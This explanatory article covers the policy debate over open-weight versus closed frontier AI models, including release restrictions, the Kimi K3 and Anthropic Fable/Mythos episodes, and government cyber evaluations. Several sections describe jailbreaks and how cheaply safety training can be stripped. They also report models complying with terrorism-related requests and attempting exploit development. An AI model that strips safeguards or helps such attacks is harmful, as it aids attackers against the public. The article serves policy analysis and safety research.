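# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: how democracies argue over restricting their release

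## Open weights, closed models and what a government can restrict

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine its behaviour. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so other people can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight ones. The argument over which kind of release is wiser goes back to 2019 and mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Democratic governments have to decide whether to limit what companies under their own law may release, and what to do about capable models that companies elsewhere have already published.

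### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple units, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. The weights are random at the start of training, so the predictions are useless. Training software compares each prediction with the word that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

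This first stage, pre-training, takes most of the computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning changes the same weights by training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can adapt a model to radiology images or a minority language, and it costs far less than pre-training.

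Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent. These refusals are part of the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The other safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests or answers and monitoring for abuse. Both run outside the weights, on the servers of whoever operates the model. A person who downloads the weights therefore gets the refusals, which more fine-tuning can remove, but not the developer's filters or monitoring.

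Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher. But it works on closed models too, since it needs only the teacher's outputs. American and Chinese developers are now in dispute over the practice.

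### Degrees of openness

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what developers release. Open-source software comes with its code, under a licence that lets anyone change and share it. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it or check how it was made. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights still matter most for governance, because access to them lets someone repurpose a model.

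Openness is also a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, shown below in slightly shortened form. The first four rows are all types of closed model.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read about the model | Google's Flamingo |
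| An app or website | Type requests | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 |
| The weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Study how the developer made the model | BLOOM |

A developer can also control when it releases a model, to whom and on what terms. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to progressively larger groups, or publishes progressively larger versions, and checks for problems between stages. With vetted access, only a chosen group can use the model. Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, used vetted access in June 2026, when it offered one underlying model in two forms. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by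 the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the general public got Fable 5, and a much smaller set of customers got Mythos 5, the same model with certain safeguards lifted.

Developers who release open weights can set terms for their use in the licence. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lets most people use the weights freely. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Clauses like this bind companies that a court can reach, but they do much less to restrain anyone else. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it.

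### One model from training to use

Kimi K3 is a convenient model to follow, because it passed through both conditions, closed and open, within a fortnight.

Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, trained K3 there. The Chinese government could have set conditions on the training run, but the American government could influence it only through export controls, which require official permission to send goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Washington had already applied such controls to advanced chips, and these evidently did not prevent K3. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays Moonshot's statement that it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent despite constrained hardware.

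On 17 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled K3 and sold access to it as a service, and on 27 July it published the weights. During those ten days, a government with authority over the company could have required testing for dangerous abilities before the weights were published. The United States and Britain have bodies that do such testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), but neither had authority over Moonshot.

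After 27 July, K3 was available as a file. Willison gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion weights. The file fits on an ordinary hard drive and is easy to copy, but running the model takes data-centre hardware. Some smaller open-weight models run on a personal device.

Governments could also restrict hosting. Hugging Face, the New York company whose site people use to download K3, could take the file down if a government ordered it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such removals as a real barrier to casual users but a weak one to determined users, who can find a copy elsewhere. Other hosts run the model on their own machines and sell the answers. When K3 was released, Willison found seven of them offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Few people own machines that could run K3, so a rule for these companies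 would cover much of its use in a given country, but it would do little about a model small enough to run on a laptop.

Export controls are harder to apply once anyone can download a model, because there is no shipment to license. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It limits what American firms may send to a listed laboratory, but does not by itself forbid anyone to download that laboratory's models.

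The remaining options are to restrict purchase and use. A government can tell its own agencies which models to buy or avoid, and because agencies are large customers, that choice influences the market. It can also bar banks or power companies from running certain models, and it can punish acts such as breaking into a network, whatever tool the offender used.

The rules along this path are of two kinds. A release restriction governs whether, when or to whom a developer may make a model available. It binds few companies and takes effect before the public has the model, but only a government with power over the developer can impose it. A use restriction governs who may run or buy a model that already exists. Any government can impose one at home, on foreign and domestic models alike, but must enforce it against hosts, businesses and possibly private individuals. In the case of K3, the only options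 open to any democracy were use restrictions and control over the supply of chips.

### Closed models are open to restriction too

Governments can restrict closed models too, although discussions of release often treat restriction as a problem for open-weight developers alone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the reason was that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort customers by nationality.

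Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the grounds for the directive, saying the company had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as the company described them in a statement to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide around 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

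Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order worked within hours because Anthropic held the weights. Had Anthropic published them in the spring, the same order would have stopped Anthropic's service but left every downloaded copy running. The episode also shows how much a closed model's users depend on decisions they have no part in, since customers in allied countries lost access the same evening as everyone else.

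### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

At the end of 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first and Tencent's Hy4 second, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The top twelve entries come from nine firms, all Chinese. The ranking excludes models with fewer than 150 billion weights, which come from a wider mix of countries. Thinking Machines, an American company, released the small Inkling 2 Mini in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mistral in France and Reflection and Poolside in the United States also work on open-weight models, and OpenAI published two in August 2025. The best closed American models are still some months ahead of all of these, a gap called the capability lag.

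Commercial circumstances explain much of the Chinese lead. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights let the company spread its model on other people's machines. The licence clause on large hosts gives Moonshot a way to earn money from this. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) lists further sources of income, including cloud services, agent platforms and paid fine-tuning. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, so its warm account is a sign of official favour.

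American companies face different incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else can run, and they would lose that advantage by publishing the weights. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some laboratories that do publish weights have trouble raising capital because investors doubt the economics of a product whose central part is free. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise finds that open-weight companies receive far less venture investment than the two closed leaders. Meanwhile, according to figures that Xinhua cites, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July, the largest share of any country.

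No democracy can impose a release restriction on these Chinese developers, so proposals for restriction often turn to a coalition of democracies that coordinate policy. The European Union is the most tightly bound of these groups and can pass laws that apply in all 27 member states. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) can agree on common positions but cannot legislate. The United States and its allies form a looser group, which has so far acted together mainly through export controls on chips and the machines that make them. These democracies do not always agree. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI for the public, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

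### Earlier releases and the aims in conflict

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold a language model back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. It released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The delays were meant to leave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), but several outside researchers rebuilt GPT-2 in whole or in part before the last stage. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In February 2023 Meta tried offering the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days someone had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a letter from the Senate Subcommittee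 on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley rebuked Meta for failing to foresee the leak, but granted that open models help research and keep a few corporations from dominating the field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks and added concern about China to the existing concern about misuse. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a record according to Fortune (2025), and GZERO Media quoted President Trump calling the release "a wakeup call for our industries".

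A government has a reason to keep the most capable weights out of general circulation to prevent serious harm, at least where a release would add much to what people can already do with other tools (its marginal risk). But the same restriction can make researchers and small companies dependent on a handful of developers, and so hold back innovation and competition. It also lets those developers, and the governments that license them, decide what people may ask a model and what it may answer. Open weights reduce that control for all users, including both dissidents and people who want to poison someone.

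## The argument that release cannot be undone

The main safety argument for restricting release is that a developer who releases a model's weights by mistake cannot undo it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 post that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The full argument has four steps.

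1. Some models can give serious help to a person planning a cyber or biological attack.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply.
3. The developer can neither see what people do with the weights nor take them back.
4. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, so the decision should come before publication.

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, though Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban. The argument does not support a general ban, because it gives no reason to withhold a model too weak to help an attacker. It also does not justify barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure some US officials were reportedly considering that month. Amodei objected that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

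### Help with an attack

For the first step to hold, a model has to help an attacker do something they could not otherwise do, or could not do as quickly or reliably. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a better test of this than a biology exam. Non-experts tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In cybersecurity, the first model that could complete any of the institute's expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, appeared in 2025.

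A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, and the strongest models of that period were closed. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the cyber abilities of this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, matched those of a leading closed model from February. So if closed models can give serious help, open-weight models will probably be able to do the same some months later.

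### What it costs to remove safeguards

The second step depends on removing the safety training being cheap and on the model still working afterwards. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a pilot benchmark run by Tech Against Terrorism, cites a case in which less than $200 cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to roughly one percent. The pilot put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two that had already lost their safety training. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals.

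Most people would not have to pay even that much, because stripped copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Hundreds of them appeared after OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

It is less certain that a model works as well after its safeguards are removed. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removal can measurably degrade performance and becomes harder as models grow, though someone has managed it on Kimi K2, the trillion-weight predecessor of K3. At OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues brought the refusals of the company's own gpt-oss to unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). But they had OpenAI's training software and staff, which an ordinary attacker lacks. The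 evidence that removal is cheap and the evidence that it leaves models undamaged therefore come largely from different experiments, and as of July 2026 nobody had shown publicly how removal would affect the newest and largest models.

For some tasks, there are few safeguards to remove. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it with its built-in safeguards intact. The model usually refused the 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, which were not framed as openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

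In that last comparison, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' outside filters switched on, as the public gets them, so the gap reflects those filters as well as the models' training. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on misuse, because it measured only what people could get by prompting, without removing the models' refusals.

Kimi K3 gave a similar result while it was still closed. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that CAISI and AISI found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The second step may therefore matter less in cybersecurity than it seems, since an attacker often has no refusal to overcome.

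### Monitoring and recall

The developer of a closed model can watch requests, ban accounts and repair a weakness for every user at once. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic made such a repair when it restored Fable 5, adding guardrails that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a less capable model. A developer of open weights can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

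Developers cannot recall a model once strangers hold copies, but some monitoring is still possible, at least for the largest models. Most users of a model the size of K3 depend on a hosting company, which can keep records and turn customers away. Users can avoid these controls if even one host is willing to do neither. *Guardrails Under Test* calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" and describes how someone with enough hardware could offer a model stripped of its safeguards as a service from a permissive country.

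A published model can also become more useful to an attacker after its release, even if its weights don't change. Programmers build "scaffolds", software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 percent compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold. A test before release therefore measures what a model can do with the scaffolds available at the time. If better scaffolds later make the model dangerous, its developer can add restrictions only if the weights were never published.

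### From permanence to a decision before publication

The fourth step relies on the fact that a developer who waits can still publish next month, but cannot reverse a release once it is made. Researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, but waiting is worthwhile if the chance of discovering a grave danger, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the benefit lost during the delay. Publishing at once is clearly better for a weak model, but for one near the frontier the choice depends on how good the tests are and whether anybody can act on the results.

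Both conditions have failed in practice. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment followed in July, too late to affect the release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, posted the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. That warning came early enough, but neither government had authority over Moonshot.

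A further weakness is that one developer's decision to withhold a model does not bind others. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and outsiders may rebuild what a developer withholds, as they did with GPT-2. Where several developers have similarly capable models, withholding one mostly delays public access to its abilities.

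Time may still be valuable because defenders can use it to repair software and strengthen other protections. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of or expect a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Released weights last indefinitely, but the danger from them may not. GPT-2's weights are still public, and the worry about them has passed. A cyber tool loses value as people repair the flaws it exploits. Biological defences can take much longer to build, so a mistake in that area could do harm for years.

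### Testing the worst version of a model

If attackers can remove a model's safeguards, testing only the version the developer plans to publish will miss much of the danger. OpenAI tried to address this by studying gpt-oss before release. In the study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do, training one version of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

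On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Testing only the release version would have missed the model's ability to answer these questions.

The results for gpt-oss were reassuring overall. OpenAI compared the version altered for biology with o3, a closed model it rated below "High", its threshold for giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model with web access. The cyber training achieved little, and no version could get through any of the simulated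 networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. Their training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so an attacker with better data might get further. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance on them than it was. A patient attacker could also keep trying. The researchers estimate that 367 attempts per problem would solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts may be feasible on a private copy of some software but are likely to deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

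They also warn about judging each release against other open models. If a new model only has to be no more than slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a mistake. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

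In the study, OpenAI accepted almost all of the irreversibility argument. It assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and that it could not take the weights back, and it made its decision before publication. It disputed only the argument's first step, and only for one model in the summer of 2025. In the same paper, OpenAI expects that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues. Such a study would then be a reason to withhold the weights.

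### Making safeguards resist tampering

Another reply is to make the safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically rehearses attacks on the model and adjusts its weights until those attacks stop working. This has worked poorly so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, and several hundred is a modest amount of work.

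O'Brien and colleagues, who work at AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, also tested a family of defences called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when a harmful subject comes up. It held up well against prompting but quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident, and might never notice.

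O'Brien and colleagues argue that these methods all fail because training added at the end tends to hide what a model knows without erasing it, so a little more training brings the knowledge back. This suggests intervening earlier, when the model first learns the material.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test of that idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Some models got the full data. For others, software first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped any document with two or more such terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. A less strict filter sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which checked whether they were about the dangerous subject. The filtering took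 less than one percent of the computing power used in training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did much worse on questions about biological threats, and scored at chance level without answer choices. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what older defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

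This changes the second step of the argument. Removing refusals releases an ability the model already has, but an attacker facing a filtered model has to supply the ability. The attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so computing power would not be much of an obstacle, but finding good training material might be. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for dangerous text, and the project that produced the stand-in and its test questions had cost more than $200,000. Nobody has established how much dangerous text an attacker would need or what it would cost.

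The most serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave the models a relevant passage, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences complement each other, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They point out that an attacker who can look up the right passage could also read it without a model's help. That is somewhat reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the hard part is combining many sources or working out why an experiment failed, which models now do well.

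These results may not carry over to other subjects or to frontier models. The models tested were small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests covered only factual biology. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but other studies found that it does not reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking ability is probably also hard to filter out. When OpenAI's cyber version of gpt-oss failed, the cause was mostly poor general skill at long tasks, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. If hacking depends on skills that every programmer wants from a model, a filter cannot remove the ability to hack without also weakening those skills.

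Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may not reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that it still did about as well in biology as a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

### Modular training

Filtering also has a drawback for the developer, because a hospital laboratory may need the virology that an attacker should not have. A developer that relies on filtering has to train one model for customers who need that knowledge and another for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get all the versions from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at the company AE Studio and two of the others at Anthropic, and Amodei's post cites the work as promising.

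Their method adds small modules to the model's layers, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is then

core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + …

where x is the input, "core" is the part that every version shares, each A is a module and each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). When the training software reaches a text about virology, it always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared part only some of the time. Virology therefore collects mainly in its own module. Setting that m to 0 afterwards takes most of the ability away.

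Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, treating virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. They measured success by a "compute ratio". If a model with virology switched off predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training, its ratio is 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the rest. The modular models closely matched filtered ones on both counts, while producing five versions took a fifth as much training. The separation improved as the models grew. When half the training texts carried no subject label, the modular models did better than the filtered ones. Their ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for the filtered models, which had trained on the unlabelled texts as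 if they were harmless.

For open weights this is still only a suggestion. A developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing, since anyone who received them could turn them back on. The remaining model would resemble a filtered one and would presumably share its weakness, which is that it can still use dangerous text that someone supplies. The attack in this study was also far milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, retraining on about half a million tokens rather than roughly 300 million. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at frontier scale (K3 has 560 times as many weights as their largest model), nor after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

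If filtering or modular training worked at the frontier, a developer could publish a model that was strong in most subjects but lacked knowledge of a few. The developer still could not recall the weights, so it would need to be confident in the result before publishing. But it could decide what to leave out of the model as well as whether to release it.

### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models are not safe either. They have strong evidence that users can evade closed models' safeguards. UK AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The effort needed varies a great deal. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, but more than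 seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

The pilot in *Guardrails Under Test* likewise found no clear division between open and closed models. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when only the stated reason for a request was changed from causing harm to doing research. The article also cites a closed commercial model that lost its safety behaviour after a few dollars of fine-tuning through the developer's own paid service.

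This evidence undermines the second step's assumption that safeguards on closed models hold. A careless closed developer may offer little more protection than a published file, and UK AISI found that some closed systems' safeguards failed about as quickly as those of open-weight ones. Keeping weights private gives a developer the opportunity to build good defences, but does not guarantee that it will.

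The third step holds up better, because the developer of a closed model can still block a jailbreak it learns of or switch the model off, as happened with Fable 5. But someone has to notice the problem first, and neither measure can take back an answer that an attacker has already saved. A closed model's mistakes can therefore be permanent too, though the developer can keep them from being repeated.

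Theft of the weights is the more damaging objection, because it removes the control that distinguishes a closed model. The thief can strip the safeguards in private, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copy. If the thief publishes the file, the outcome is the same as an open release, as with the LLaMA leak. A state that stole a frontier model would more likely keep it to itself, so fewer actors would have it, though perhaps more capable ones. The case for deciding before publication still stands, because release makes the loss of control certain rather than merely possible. But a rule that kept weights private without requiring developers to secure them well would leave part of the danger.

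## How much an open release adds to the danger

Publishing a dangerous model does little damage if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do with other available tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by this marginal risk. Under the framework, an analyst names a specific threat, works out how much harm it already causes and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds. The analyst also considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

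### The same model in two worlds

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to break into the networks of small companies, and 20 of them succeed with existing tools. A developer is about to publish a model that would raise the number to 50. If nothing comparable is available, the marginal risk of the release is 50 − 20 = 30 break-ins a year. Now suppose a rival has already published a model with which 48 attackers succeed. Releasing the same model would then add only 2 break-ins a year.

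A closed model of equal ability may add far fewer break-ins. If its safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, 100 of the 1,000 get its help and succeed at the higher rate of 5 percent, for 5 break-ins. The other 900 succeed at the old rate of 2 percent, for 18 more. The total is 23, so publishing the open-weight model adds 27, bringing it to 50. If the safeguards stopped nobody, publishing would add nothing. People who defend a release by pointing out that closed models can already do the same thing are therefore relying on those models having weak safeguards.

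The added danger also depends on how soon a rival would publish an equally capable model. If one will do so in four months, the developer's release causes only four months of extra break-ins, or 10 of the 30.

OpenAI's researchers warned in their study of gpt-oss that the choice of baseline can also hide a large change. If ten releases each add 3 break-ins a year, the yearly total rises from 20 to 50, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. An honest assessment would give both the increase since the last available model and the increase since before any of the releases.

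### Measuring the capability lag

Estimates of marginal risk rarely give a number of additional break-ins. Government testers instead measure the capability lag, which is easier. They give an open-weight model and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

CAISI first combines many tests into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each task gets a difficulty D and each model an ability A, and the scale is set so that

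odds of solving the task = 10^((A − D)/400)

A model whose ability score equals a task's difficulty score succeeds half the time. A model rated 400 points above the task succeeds about 91 percent of the time. Plotting ability scores against release dates gives one line for American models and another for Chinese models, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses direct matching. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also put the models into simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided.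 The best documented network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 stand beside AISI's below.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
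| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes used partly different tests but matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model in cybersecurity, which makes a fluke less likely.

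AISI treats the simulated-network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The networks also have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

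The lag doesn't account for cost, and the open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker with many possible victims may prefer a weaker model that costs a fortieth as much.

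How far an open model appears to trail closed ones can depend a good deal on the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview, an April model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, all three models scored between 89 and 93. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and once every model scores near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

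*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that the private security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. Those firms tested investigation and the discovery of flaws. CAISI also tested exploit development, on which GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Much of the disagreement about how far behind open-weight models are arises because some tests cover only finding flaws, while others also cover exploiting them.

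### Kimi K3 in July

Kimi K3 moved the open-weight frontier forward within six weeks of GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI assessed K3 jointly, and NIST posted the assessment before the weights came out. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the same test of exploit development, where GLM-5.2 now scored 24 percent. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It gives credit for each stage from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. K3 never reached that last stage, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

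On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

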